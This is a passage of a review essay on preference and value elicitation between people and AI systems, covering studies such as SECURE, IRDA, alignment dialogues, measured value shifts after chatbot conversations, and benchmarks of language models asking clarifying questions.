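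The robot starts with a set of mental models the user might have. For each model, it finds the states that every successful plan must pass through, and treats these as things the user may want but hasn't asked for. If one plan can pass through all of these states, the robot carries it out without asking questions. Otherwise, it asks about individual states, choosing questions that minimize the expected cost of asking. Tulli and colleagues prove that the robot has to examine only finitely many models if the numbers of states and actions are finite. Whether a state is unavoidable depends on which outcomes are possible, not on how probable they are.

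Suppose a user asks an AI to bring back a valley's native flowers and believes that this requires volunteers to weed by hand. If volunteers can still do the job, the AI has them do it. If the invasive plants have spread to cliffs that nobody can climb safely, the AI asks whether the volunteers' involvement mattered in itself. Tulli and colleagues assume that a user can correctly answer yes or no when the robot names a state, without expecting users to list everything they took for granted. A user who has never thought about why the volunteers matter may not be able to answer correctly.

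### Whether concepts have to come first

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that people and AI systems need shared concepts before anyone can try to align their values. One of their examples is a young child who thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into each. The child and an adult may find it hard to agree on a fair way to share the juice even if both want equal shares, because they have different concepts of what makes two amounts equal.

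Using the same words does not guarantee the same concepts. The paper cites an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow behind the animal. It also uses a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, a part of a rabbit, or a stage in a rabbit's life, and the evidence fits all of them. People usually understand each other because they have similar bodies and experiences and adjust to each other as they talk. For words like "love" and "democracy", according to the paper, shared experience is often not enough even between people, though it gives them a starting point for discussion.

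The case for shared concepts is convincing, but the case for always learning concepts before values is less so. The joint learner in the mazes inferred the walker's picture of the maze and the walker's preference at the same time, and used each to help estimate the other. Miles's argument that values guide how people extend their concepts is another reason to doubt the strict order.

### A robot that has never heard of a granny smith

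In the maze experiment, the learner already had both possible pictures. The problem is harder when the right concept is missing from the learner's list, as patients' consent was in the tumour example. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018) distinguishes this unawareness from confidently mislabelling something.

Rubavicius, Fagan and colleagues (2025), in *SECURE*, built a system for a robot arm that can add a concept during a conversation. In their main example, the user tells the robot to put the two granny smith apples in a basket, and the robot does not know the term "granny smith". It proceeds as follows:

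1. It adds the term to its vocabulary. If it has no evidence about the term, it gives each object a probability of one half of being a granny smith.
2. It translates what the user says into logical formulas, including what the words imply. "The two granny smiths" implies that there are exactly two.
3. It considers every way of labelling the objects that agrees with the formulas, and from these it works out the probability that each object is a granny smith.
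4. It averages the visual features of the likely granny smiths, and separately those of the likely others. It judges new objects by comparing them with the two averages.

The implications can save the robot a lot of work. With six apples on the table, there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to decide which are granny smiths. If exactly two are, there are only 15. The next table gives the number of possibilities left after one further message from the user:

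| What the user does next | Using the implications | Using only the literal words |
|---|---|---|
| Says "No. This is a golden delicious" when the robot picks up an apple | 10 | 64 |
| Points to "a granny smith" | 5 | 32 |
| Points to "the two granny smiths" | 1 | 16 |

When the user corrects the robot by saying "This is a golden delicious", the correction implies that the robot should not have picked up this apple, so it cannot be a granny smith. The robot could not infer this from the literal meaning alone, which contains no information about granny smiths. If the robot says it has finished and the user replies "No. This is a granny smith", the robot learns that this apple is a granny smith and that it still belongs in the basket.

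The robot also has to decide whether to ask a question or attempt the task. The reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, so if the robot is right about the apples with probability p, the expected reward for acting is 2p − 1. Asking a question carries a penalty that rises with the number of objects the user must point to and the number of descriptive terms in the question. For each option, the robot adds up the expected reward and the information it expects to gain, using weights it learned from practice in simulation, and it chooses the option with the highest total.

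Rubavicius and colleagues compared the full system with two simpler ones, one that could ask questions but ignored the implications of the answers and one that learned only from corrections. The three systems moved simulated blocks over a series of 60 tasks, starting with no knowledge of the words for colours, shapes and textures. Both systems that could ask questions earned significantly more reward than the one that could not. The full system was also the best at working out which objects an instruction referred to, on average doing 5 per cent better than the system that ignored implications and 10 per cent better than the one that learned only from corrections.

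In a variation, the robots began with a bias towards applying every texture word to every object. The full system stayed about as accurate as before, while the accuracy of the system without implications fell to roughly that of the system that could not ask questions. When the robots were instead biased towards assuming that the words did not apply, accuracy did not differ significantly between the systems. Most implications are about which objects a word does not apply to, and the robots with this bias already assumed that it did not.

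Rubavicius and colleagues then used a real robot and five varieties of apple. The robot had to find the two granny smiths on four tables in turn, and they ran all 24 possible orders of the tables:

| System | Total reward | Total cost | Accuracy at the start of a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections only | −3.70 | −7.70 | 50.5% |
| Questions without implications | −3.45 | −7.45 | 45.1% |
| Full system | 0.47 | −3.63 | 51.6% |

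The accuracy measure counts both granny smiths that the robot missed and other apples that it mistook for them. The full system had significantly better reward and cost, but not significantly better accuracy. The cost of questions helps explain this. In this experiment, "Show me the two granny smiths" cost 0.2 for each apple the user had to point to and 0.6 for the term, a total of 1. A robot that asked this at every table and then succeeded would have a reward of 0. The full system's reward of 0.47 is close to that, which suggests that it still relied on the user to point out the apples at most tables. It had become much better at choosing questions, but after so few tables there is little evidence that it had learned to recognize a granny smith.

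The robot can add a concept in this way only if the concept matches a difference it can already detect. Its vision system produces a list of numbers for each object, and "granny smith" becomes a region in the space of those numbers. The programmers avoided most of Quine's problem by deciding that the new words describe whole objects. "Organic" would be harder to learn, because an organic apple may look the same as any other. "Free of human intent" is hard for the same reason, since a photograph of a stream does not show whether somebody meant to change the stream.

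### Asking which features matter

A robot may know all the relevant concepts without knowing which ones the user cares about. In many systems, including the standard method for training language models from human feedback, people compare two examples and say which is better. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, point out that people's answers don't show why they prefer one example. A cook might choose a mushroom for its flavour, and a collector might choose the same one for its exotic look.

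Peng and colleagues also ask which mushroom the user prefers in each respect, such as size or colour, and ask the user to describe in words which features were important. The learning program treats any feature the user did not mention as irrelevant. It creates new training examples by swapping the unmentioned features between the two mushrooms while keeping the user's verdict. If the mushrooms differ in four unmentioned features, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations of swaps, counting the original pair, so one answer yields 15 extra comparisons.

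Peng and colleagues tested this with simulated users and mushrooms that varied in six features. The full method learned accurate preferences from fewer comparisons than a program that only asked which mushroom was better. Each of the method's two additions helped by itself, but the two together worked best. The paper shows the reduction in comparisons as learning curves and gives no overall figure. The reduction was largest when only one of the six features mattered to the user. The method also did better than plain comparisons on a flight-booking task that used descriptions written by real people, which the language model GPT-4 converted into lists of relevant features.

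In a study with 36 participants, the full method again learned more accurately than the alternatives. Participants who rated every feature found the task significantly harder and took longer than those who only compared mushrooms. Those who compared mushrooms and also described the important features in words did not differ significantly from the comparison-only group in difficulty, frustration or time. But with only 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

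Treating silence about a feature as indifference is risky when users have not considered every feature. Suppose a user prefers one valley to another and mentions only its native flowers. The preferred valley is also unsprayed, while the other has been sprayed with herbicide. The program swaps this feature to create an example in which the user prefers a sprayed valley with more flowers to an unsprayed one with fewer. From enough such examples, it will learn that the user does not mind spraying, when the user has not thought about it. The program could avoid this mistake by asking about spraying directly, but only if spraying was already on its list of features.

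### Teachers who are unsure themselves

In all these experiments, the right answer exists before the learner starts. The programmers gave each maze walker a favourite goal. A program with the correct labels answered the robot's questions about the simulated blocks. Peng and colleagues gave their participants written scoring rules and trained them to calculate how tasty each mushroom was, so the study measured how well people can communicate a known preference. In *Processing Embodied Conversation for Interactive Task Learning*, the thesis behind the apple experiments, Rubavičius (2025) describes the teacher as a domain expert, which is reasonable for apples because an expert can say what a granny smith is. As in CIRL, however, only the learner is then uncertain.

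A user who is unsure what "wild" means could give the robot contradictory statements. Suppose the user points out "the two wild meadows" in a valley with six, and later says that a third is wild too. The robot has already inferred from the first statement that the third meadow is not wild. No way of labelling the meadows agrees with both statements, so the formula for the robot's probabilities divides by zero. Kosoy's rule of using the later answer would avoid the contradiction, but the robot would also have to withdraw everything it had inferred from the earlier one.

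An AI can become overconfident about what a user means even if it allows for mistaken answers. Suppose the user is 75 per cent sure that "wild" means untouched and, when the AI asks them to choose a meaning, says "untouched" three times out of four and "native species" otherwise. The AI assumes that the user has a settled meaning in mind and reports it correctly 75 per cent of the time. After 20 questions, it has 15 answers for "untouched" and 5 for "native species". Each answer multiplies the odds by 3 in one direction or the other, so if the AI started with even odds, they are now 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1, in favour of "untouched", even though the user is as unsure as before.

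This false certainty can change what the AI does. Suppose that leaving the valley alone has the same rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 as before, and that a compromise, restocking half the valley, is worth 0.75 under either meaning. The AI rejects the compromise because it expects almost 0.9 from leaving the valley alone, whereas the user expects only 0.7 and would choose the compromise. If the AI had asked how probable "untouched" was, as in Dialogic RL, a single answer of 75 per cent would have been enough for it to choose the compromise too.

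## Studies in which people explain their values to an AI

Peng and colleagues' mushroom study had scoring rules to test against, but researchers have none when participants bring their own values. They usually rely instead on the judgements each person makes after the conversation. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) used this approach in an experiment with 388 people. Some participants spent five minutes answering questions from the language model GPT-4, while others wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled examples. Everyone then judged new cases, and the researchers tested how well GPT-4 could predict each person's judgements from their earlier answers, paragraph or labels.

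Li and colleagues call their method generative active task elicitation (GATE) because the model writes its own questions instead of picking them from a fixed list. The model could invent cases for the user to judge, ask yes-or-no questions, or ask open ones. It asked about when, if ever, it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, which articles the user would like to read, and which email addresses a program should accept. In six of ten comparisons, GPT-4 predicted people's judgments better after questioning them than after reading a paragraph they had written. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraph on every topic, though the groups were too small to rule out chance on the bread question. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing.

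One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", and later accepted an address that ended in ".edu". Li and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the later judgement. Using the later judgement is probably right here, since the participant seems to have forgotten about universities. But if a user says that a wild valley has no paths, and then calls a valley with a path wild, they may have been careless the second time or changed their mind in between.

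### Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment

Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, built a system called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA) for users who have not worked out what they mean by a value. They presented it again in a shorter paper, *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). They included reflection because of the theory that people often construct preferences when someone asks for them.

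In their main test, the value was respect and the setting was a simulated farm. Four agents each own an orchard in one corner of a small grid. A blue agent earns rewards for picking apples but not for picking up garbage. The user watches recordings of the blue agent and says whether it is behaving respectfully.

The system groups more than a thousand recordings by similarity and shows the user the most typical one from each group, so that a few examples cover a wide range of behaviour. The user explains their verdict on each one in one to three sentences.

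A language model then reads the explanations, guesses which features the user is relying on, and suggests others the user has not mentioned. For example, if the user has talked only about boundaries, the model might reply that the user seems to consider the agent respectful because it stays in its own orchard, and ask whether picking up garbage or stealing apples also matters. The user says whether the guess is right and whether the other features should count. Users who change their minds can explain the first recordings again.

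Next, the system looks for a recording that it cannot classify. If the model gives "respectful" a probability of p and "disrespectful" a probability of q, its uncertainty is

U = 1 − |p − q|.

U is 0.02 when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, so there is little point in asking, and 0.9 when they are 0.55 and 0.45. The system asks about the recording with the highest U, adds the user's explanation to the conversation, and repeats this until U is low for every recording.

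Finally, Blair and colleagues turn the conversation into the reward function without training a new model on it. They give the language model the whole conversation and a new recording in text form, and the model returns 1 if it classifies the behaviour as respectful by this user's standards and 0 if not.

This is much easier to build than Dialogic RL, but it lacks two features that Kosoy wanted. Her queries have a fixed formal meaning, whereas here the meaning of the user's words depends on how a particular language model interprets them. The reward function also can't represent the user's own uncertainty, since it returns 1 or 0 even if the user says they are only 60 per cent sure.

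### Accuracy in the two studies

Blair and colleagues tested the system with 21 people in the farm study and nine others in a study using dilemmas from the Moral Machine. In these dilemmas, a self-driving car must either stay on course or swerve, and each choice harms different people or animals. All 30 participants came from the University of Waterloo. Conversations took about 16 minutes on average in the farm study and 18 in the Moral Machine study. To save time, Blair and colleagues let each participant revise their explanations only once and ran the search for uncertain cases only once. Participants then labelled 50 scenes, and Blair and colleagues used 20 of these to test the reward functions.

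They compared IRDA with a simpler method in which a language model sees the user's explained examples but has no reflective exchange to draw on. They also trained small neural networks on up to 30 labels from one person, or on the labels of all participants together. The table gives the average percentage of scenes that each method classified correctly:

| Method | Respect on the farm (21 people) | Car dilemmas (9 people) |
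|---|---|---|
| IRDA | 68 | 65 |
| Explained examples without reflection | 59 | 53 |
| Network trained on 30 labels from the same person | 59 | 79 |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48 | 77 |

The farm figures are balanced accuracies, which average the success rates on respectful and disrespectful scenes. If 16 of 20 scenes were respectful, a program that always answered "respectful" would be right 80 per cent of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50 per cent. IRDA's 68 per cent is therefore well short of a reliable account of what someone means by respect, though it is impressive for a method that used four explained examples per person.

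IRDA's lead over the simpler method was 9 points on the farm (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 13) and 12 points on the car dilemmas (4 to 27). The second estimate is about as precise as a test on nine people can be. Blair and colleagues show the spread of individual scores in charts but give only the averages as numbers. Individual scores would be rough anyway, because someone whose reward function is right 68 per cent of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 50 to 85 per cent on 20 scenes.

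The two papers describe the simpler method differently, though they report the same accuracies. In the 2024 version, the method used only the explanations that participants gave before reflecting. In the 2025 version, it selects examples just as IRDA does and lacks only the reflective dialogue. If the 2024 description is right, IRDA had more of the user's words, and some of its lead may come from that extra information.

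For the car dilemmas, a person who labelled 30 scenes got a better reward function than one who talked to IRDA about six. The networks trained on those labels received a list of features, such as the number and type of people in danger. Networks that worked from pictures scored 67 per cent when trained on one person's labels and 77 per cent when trained on everyone's. Talking was most useful on the farm, where participants disagreed more and the networks had no list of relevant features. The 2025 paper says that IRDA ran on GPT-3.5, so IRDA's accuracy is a poor guide to what a current model could do with the same conversations.

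Nobody trained an agent with these reward functions. Blair and colleagues cite earlier work in which an agent was about as accurate as its reward model. An agent that searches hard for high rewards could do worse, for the same reason Taylor worried about small errors of translation.

### Twelve features of respect

Participants mentioned 12 features that could make the blue agent respectful or disrespectful. The most common was whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and one participant used nothing else. Three participants used seven features each. Some participants thought entering a neighbour's orchard was acceptable if the neighbour had entered the agent's orchard first. Others cared whether the agent collected garbage before eating an apple, or whether an orchard's owner was away when the agent went in. Many of these judgements depend on the order of events, so a reward function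 based only on the present state of the farm would not capture them.

Only one pair of participants used the same set of features. To measure overlap, Blair and colleagues divided the number of features that two people shared by the number that either of them used. If one person considers boundaries and garbage, and another considers boundaries, apples and efficiency, they share one feature out of four, so their overlap is 0.25. The average overlap was 0.36 for respect and 0.46 for the car dilemmas. In the car dilemmas, eight of the nine participants wanted to minimize deaths, and eight considered whether pedestrians were obeying the traffic rules.

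The labels also differed. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.34 for the farm and 0.46 for the dilemmas. (The discussion in the 2024 paper gives 0.23 for the farm, which conflicts with its results section.) Blair and colleagues argue that the disagreement on the farm reflects real differences in what people mean, because a network trained on one person's labels did better than chance while the one trained on all 630 labels did not.

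This argument is weaker than it looks. A kappa of 0.34 means that people agreed more often than they would by chance, so a network that had learned the majority's view would also have predicted individuals better than chance. The pooled network seems not to have learned the majority's view. Its 630 labels covered few distinct scenes because everyone labelled the same 50. The explanations are better evidence that people had different concepts. If one person says that respect means staying out of other orchards and another says that it means clearing up garbage, they are plainly not making random errors about one shared idea.

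In the valley case, an AI should therefore not infer one user's concept of "wild" from what other users said. But 21 students are too few to show how common any particular concept of respect is, and people may disagree more about a farm of coloured squares than about a familiar situation, because they have no settled customs for such a farm.

### What people accept from a support agent

In *AI Alignment Dialogues*, Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2022) discuss support agents, which are programs that help people exercise, eat better or take their medicine. The paper proposes that an agent and its user hold "alignment dialogues" whenever the agent's help does not match what the user needs or wants.

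Chen and colleagues prefer conversation to behavioural data mainly because a support agent is there to help people change. Behavioural records might show that someone spends evenings on the sofa, but that person may have installed the agent to help them go running. Chen and colleagues also argue, citing Armstrong and Mindermann, that values and goals are hard to infer from behaviour. Finally, users can correct an agent that talks about goals more easily than one that relies on patterns in sensor data. In their example, John complains about his exercise schedule, and the agent asks whether he has lost his motivation. He hasn't, but he wants more variety and asks for swimming.

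Chen and colleagues also hope that open conversation will reduce the risk of manipulation, because manipulation bypasses a person's decision-making instead of engaging with it. This hope is reasonable for an agent that only asks questions, but their agent may also try to persuade users to keep to their goals, and it would have information from earlier conversations about which arguments work on them.

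Thirteen people, with an average age of 26, took part in two online focus groups about how they would like such dialogues to go. They read six scenarios about a user named John, each with one or two written versions of the conversation, and imagined themselves in his place. In one scenario, the agent recommends that John cycle to work for his health, and he does cycle, but for the environment. The agent's advice is right only by accident, and it would go wrong if the two reasons favored different choices, for instance if John could get the same exercise by driving to a gym.

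Asking John for his reasons would prevent this, but most participants disliked the versions in which the agent probed for them. If John says he will not run because it is raining, the agent might keep asking until it learns that he values comfort. Participants found this annoying or irrelevant, even when they understood the purpose. One said that it "just gives me guilt". Some thought the agent sounded sarcastic when it acknowledged John's values, and they found it odd when it asked whether a lapse was a one-time exception. One participant, however, preferred a version because it tried to understand their reasoning.

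Participants were happier with an agent that suggested another day or a smaller amount of exercise, and that explained why a meal was a bad choice instead of just calling it one. They wanted sympathy when they were tired. In general, they were willing to let the agent start the conversation as long as they could respond. One participant wanted to choose between a tough trainer and a gentle one.

In *Acquiring Semantic Knowledge for User Model Updates via Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (2023), a later account of the same focus groups, Chen and colleagues consider several explanations for why participants disliked questions about values. The questions may be too abstract or unfamiliar, or come too early or at a bad moment. People may also hear "Why?" as a demand to justify themselves. This last explanation would fit the farm study, where participants explained their judgments of somebody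 else's behaviour and many said the exchange had helped them think. However, the focus groups read conversations that other people had written, so some participants might have minded the questions more, and others less, in a conversation of their own.

If the dislike is real, it affects Dialogic RL, because an AI often needs to know why a user prefers something before it can apply the user's concept to new cases. Users who find the questions intrusive may give short answers or stop replying, and the AI would then learn least about the concepts they find hardest to explain.

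An AI could infer a user's values from ordinary conversation instead of asking about them directly. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants chatted casually with a chatbot called Day over a few weeks. In two-hour interviews, they then examined an AI's description of their values based on the chats, its attempts to take a stance in their voice, and its explanations. The study was designed to examine how people perceive such a description, not to measure how well it predicts their choices. A person may recognize themselves in a flattering description that would lead to a wrong prediction of their next decision.

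### Measuring the interviewer's influence

Li and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's questions had changed people's minds. For each test case, they compared the share of "yes" answers among people who had talked to the model with the share among people who had only written a paragraph. The shares were similar, so they concluded that the questions had no effect.

The check could have missed substantial effects of the conversation. Only 20 to 30 people wrote a paragraph on each topic, so a difference of 20 percentage points on any single case could arise by chance. The share answering "yes" would also stay the same if the conversation moved some people towards "yes" and as many others towards "no". Writing about one's preferences may also change them, so the comparison group may have shifted too.

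*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested for such changes in 200 adults in the United States. Participants read three real dilemmas and wrote advice about each. In one, someone has been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner likes the city where they live. After writing each piece of advice, participants filled in a questionnaire on which values matter to them. They worked on the first and third dilemmas without AI. On the second, 150 of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (50 people each), and the other 50 read a fixed text that an AI had written about the same considerations.

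Rahman and colleagues tried to make the models neutral. They instructed each one to act as a thinking partner that never recommends an action, and their instructions named no values. Every conversation opened with the same scripted question about what was worth weighing, so the model could not begin by agreeing with the user's first inclination. Participants then typed freely, for five messages or up to ten minutes.

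The main measure is the average importance of personal values, such as achievement and independence, minus the average importance of social values, such as tradition and concern for others. Participants rated each item from 1 to 6, so someone who averages 4.0 on personal values and 4.4 on social ones has a score of −0.4. That is close to where the groups started. To find the effect of conversation, Rahman and colleagues took the change in each group that talked to a model and subtracted the change in the group that read the text:

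| Model | Extra change right after the conversation |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +0.43 |
| Claude | +0.38 |
| Gemini | +0.31 |

All three effects were statistically significant and large enough to move the average participant from slightly favouring social values to slightly favouring personal ones. Most of the change came from higher ratings for self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. People did not report caring much less about others. By the end of the third dilemma the effects had disappeared, with differences from the reading group between −0.06 and +0.08.

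An AI that asked about someone's values at the end of such a conversation might therefore record priorities that the person would not report half an hour later. Kosoy's rule of using the later answer would help only if the AI asked again after a pause, preferably after the user had thought about something else. The fading also does not show that the original priorities were right. The conversation could have drawn participants' attention to interests they usually neglect, and they could then have gone back to neglecting them.

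It is unclear what in the conversations caused the change. People who talked to a model spent about four minutes longer on the dilemma than people who read the text, and Rahman and colleagues say that their design cannot separate the effect of interaction from that of time. The uniformity of the replies may also have contributed. Replies by the same model to different people about the same dilemma had an average similarity of nearly 0.9, where 1 means identical in meaning, compared with about 0.5 for the participants' own messages. People who raised different concerns therefore received much the same replies.

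Participants' advice also shared more words and ideas with the replies they had received than with the replies the same model had given someone else about the same dilemma. They rarely copied phrases, and Rahman and colleagues found no sign that the advice became more alike across participants. The study did not score which course of action people recommended, so nobody knows whether the shift in values changed any verdicts. Li and colleagues looked only at verdicts, which may be why their result differs, since a person can rate achievement more highly than before and still tell a stranger to stay with their partner.

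Users would have trouble noticing this influence. Participants' ratings of the model on seven measures, including intelligence, likeability and trustworthiness, did not significantly predict whose values had changed. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study of writing assistants that favoured one side of a debate. Most people in that study were unaware of the assistant's influence, and warnings did not reduce it.

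The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and others in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements did so for two weeks, while neutral chats about something else had no effect. An AI that interviews a user about "wild" falls between these two cases, because it has no side to argue for but has to discuss the concept the user is unsure of.

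These experiments measure the influence of a whole conversation without separating the effects of question order, the AI's suggested wording, and its agreement with the user. Each would be simple to test. Researchers could ask half of the users about footpaths first and the other half about native flowers first. They could have the AI suggest different features to different people, or approve of an opinion in some conversations and stay neutral in others. Rahman and colleagues kept the opening question fixed, which protects their experiment against early flattery but does not show how large the effect of that flattery would be.

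### Clearer concepts or merely different ones

Blair and colleagues interviewed their participants after the labelling, and many said that their idea of respect had developed. Seven of the 21 had revised their explanations when given the chance. Several had started with a simple rule about boundaries and came to consider more than that. The model's suggestions helped two participants narrow down what they cared about and led two others to think about respect in new ways. Another kept their original view.

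These reports show that the dialogue affected people's concepts, but a concept with more features is not necessarily clearer. The participant who judged only by whether the agent stayed in its orchard could decide any scene immediately. Someone who goes from one feature to seven may have discovered what they care about, or may now be unsure how to weigh features such as garbage and apples against each other.

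Participants labelled the scenes only after the dialogue, so IRDA's better accuracy does not show whether the model's questions uncovered existing concerns or created new ones, which is the difference between Kosoy's legitimate and illegitimate changes. Suppose a participant at first considers only boundaries, but starts to consider garbage too after the model asks about it. Their labels will then depend on garbage. IRDA will predict those labels well because it has the conversation in which the model suggested garbage and the participant agreed, while a method that has only the participant's earlier explanations will do worse. The accuracy figures would be the same if the participant had cared about garbage all along.

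The system relies on the user to confirm that their idea of the value is stable before it leaves the reflection stage. The studies allowed only one revision, so they could not show whether a second round of suggestions would have changed that idea again.

A better test would have people label the same scenes twice before the dialogue and twice after it, some days apart. If a user's two verdicts match on 14 of 20 meadows before the dialogue and on 19 after it, the concept has become more definite. It might still be the AI's concept, since a user who adopts a simple rule from the AI will also be consistent. To check, researchers could randomly assign each user to one of two AI interviewers that suggest different features, such as food for insects and the ancestry of the plants. If both groups end up with similar verdicts, the dialogue has probably helped users find something they already cared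 about. If users become consistent but the two groups' verdicts differ, the interviewers have supplied the concept. Li, Blair, Chen, Rahman and their colleagues did not run such a test.

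## Tests of how well language models ask about preferences

An AI that interviews a user about "wild" has to choose informative questions and then use the answers to revise its estimate of what the user wants in the right direction. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured these two abilities separately in language models and found that weakness in either one can keep the other from improving during training.

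### Self-locking

In the preference task, a program holds a hidden list of weights, which represent how much a user cares about each attribute of some items. The model knows the attributes of every item and has to work out the weights. In the main version, the model picks two or three attributes and a pair of items in each round, and the program reports which item the user prefers on those attributes alone.

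Suppose the items are two valleys, where A scores 0.8 for native flowers and 0.3 for solitude, and B scores 0.4 and 0.9. A user who adds up the weighted scores prefers A only if flowers matter more than 1.5 times as much as solitude, so either answer narrows down the weights. If A were better in both respects, the model would learn nothing from the answer. Zou and colleagues therefore count a question as informative if each item beats the other on at least one chosen attribute. This measure is rough, because a model could get a perfect score by repeating one good question ten times. The researchers measure how well the model uses answers by how much closer its estimate moves to the hidden weights.

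In the medical task, MediQ, the model reads a short description of a patient and asks for more information before choosing among a few answers to a medical question. Another language model plays the patient. A good question brings out new clinical facts, and a model that uses the reply well becomes more confident in the correct answer relative to the wrong answer it considers most likely.

Researchers usually train models for such tasks with reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result. When Zou and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, this way, its rewards rose, but its questions became no more informative and its use of answers improved only a little. To find out why, they kept the questions fixed and used hand-written rules or a stronger model to interpret the answers. Informative questions then correlated much more strongly with high rewards. When Qwen interpreted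 the answers itself, a good question often made no difference to the result, so the training gave Qwen little credit for asking it.

Poor questions also make it harder for a model to learn to use answers, because they produce few answers worth learning from. The model can then gain more reward by improving its first guess than by using the answers. Zou and colleagues tested this in MediQ by replacing everything the patient said with "Unknown". Training had made the model better at the task and less dependent on the patient's answers. Without them, its score fell by 5.5 points, compared with 10.75 for the untrained model.

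Zou and colleagues call this trap self-locking, and they prove a limit on how fast a model can leave it. Let I be the informativeness of the model's questions and C its ability to use answers. If both are low, a small training step of size η improves them by at most about

ΔI ≤ ηαC and ΔC ≤ η(β₁I + β₂C),

where α, β₁ and β₂ are constants that depend on the task. If all three constants are 1, η is 0.1, and I and C are both 0.01, one step adds at most 0.001 to I and 0.002 to C. The proof needs several technical assumptions, and it shows that escape is slow, not that it is impossible.

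The proposed remedy, AReW, gives the model feedback on individual steps. It marks a question +1 if it brought out something new and −1 if it did not. After each answer, the model states its confidence in each candidate, and the mark depends on whether its confidence in the right one went up. Training then moves credit from the steps marked −1 to those marked +1 within the same conversation. If a conversation has two good questions and four bad ones, each good question gains half a unit of credit and each bad one loses a quarter. The reward for the final result stays the same.

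The next table gives the percentage of successful runs on three of the tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, had no special training.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary training | Qwen2.5-7B, AReW | Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training | Llama-3.1-8B, AReW | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, two attributes per question | 24.0 | 49.3 | 27.3 | 54.7 | 17.1 |
| Preferences, three attributes per question | 18.3 | 80.3 | 11.0 | 77.7 | 21.2 |
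| MediQ | 50.5 | 61.3 | 63.5 | 70.8 | 74.7 |

The gains on preferences are large, and for Qwen most of the gain with three attributes came from marking its use of answers. Marking only its questions raised its score to just 32.0. On MediQ, o4-mini did better without the training than either small model did with it, so more capable models may need the training less. Zou and colleagues did not train any large models, so it is unclear from these results whether self-locking affects them.

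Some of the differences may also be due to chance. When Zou and colleagues reversed a tenth of the marks, Qwen's score fell from 80.3 to 40.0, but when they reversed a fifth, it fell only to 65.0. With half reversed, the marks carry no information and should not help according to the paper's theory, yet Qwen scored 30.3, 12 points above ordinary training. Differences of that size between single runs are therefore weak evidence, but the gain of 62 points is much too large to be due to chance.

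### Models that answer instead of asking

In the preference game, the model asks something in every round, but an ordinary assistant can skip the questions and guess. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) built a test called VagueBench from real requests to a commercial assistant. They removed information from each request in two stages. For example, a request to summarize an article in five bullet points about its economic implications first loses its goal, the summary, and then its details, leaving only "Help me work on this article." A language model with the full request plays the user and reveals a missing piece only when the tested model asks about it.

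The table shows how often each model's first reply was a question, as a percentage of 250 requests of each kind. Zhang and colleagues tried the methods in the last two rows on Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model.

| Model | Goal missing | Goal and details missing | Nothing missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6 | 10.8 | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8 | 8.4 | not given |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4 | 3.6 | not given |
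| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, told to ask | 38.4 | 47.2 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained to ask | 88.4 | 91.2 | 5.2 |

Most of this reluctance looks like habit. A single instruction made Qwen ask questions roughly twenty times as often, although it then asked almost as often about complete requests as about incomplete ones. Gemini asked about only nine of the vaguest requests, but when it did, it recovered 0.80 missing pieces per question, close to the trained model's 0.87. The test does not cover the newer models that the three companies have since released.

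The training method, DialogGRPO, avoids the sparse rewards that cause self-locking. Before training starts, a strong model that can see the missing information proposes several questions for each stage of a conversation, and the simulated user answers them. Each question gets a score for the pieces of missing information it reveals and for the quality of the final answers that later become possible. Qwen learns to favour questions that score above the average for their stage, without seeing the missing information. The training also taught Qwen to ask nothing when no question would help.

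The skill carried over only partly to other tests. The trained Qwen asked for clarification on 16.3 per cent of the ambiguous factual questions in one test, compared with 1.1 per cent before training and 5.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. In a simulated booking service, it completed 24.7 per cent of the tasks, up from 11.4 per cent before training, but GPT-5.4 completed 39.9 per cent.

Choosing a useful question is a separate skill from knowing when to ask one. *QuestBench* (2025) tests whether a model can pick the question that would supply the missing fact in a reasoning problem. OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly on 98 per cent of simple equations and 91 per cent of school mathematics word problems, but on only 50 per cent of logic puzzles and 42 per cent of planning problems. None of the problems involve a user's preferences. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the low scores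 should not count against current models.

A model can also score well on a test for reasons that have little to do with its questions. In *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a model plans a trip for a simulated traveller, played by GPT-4o, who only hints at what they want. For example, a traveller who prefers direct flights says that their schedule is always tight. When models could recommend just one option for each part of the trip, GPT-4o had the best score, 0.33 out of 1. Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered the largest share of preferences, 34 per cent, but the traveller volunteered about a quarter of those, and only after a stretch without progress.

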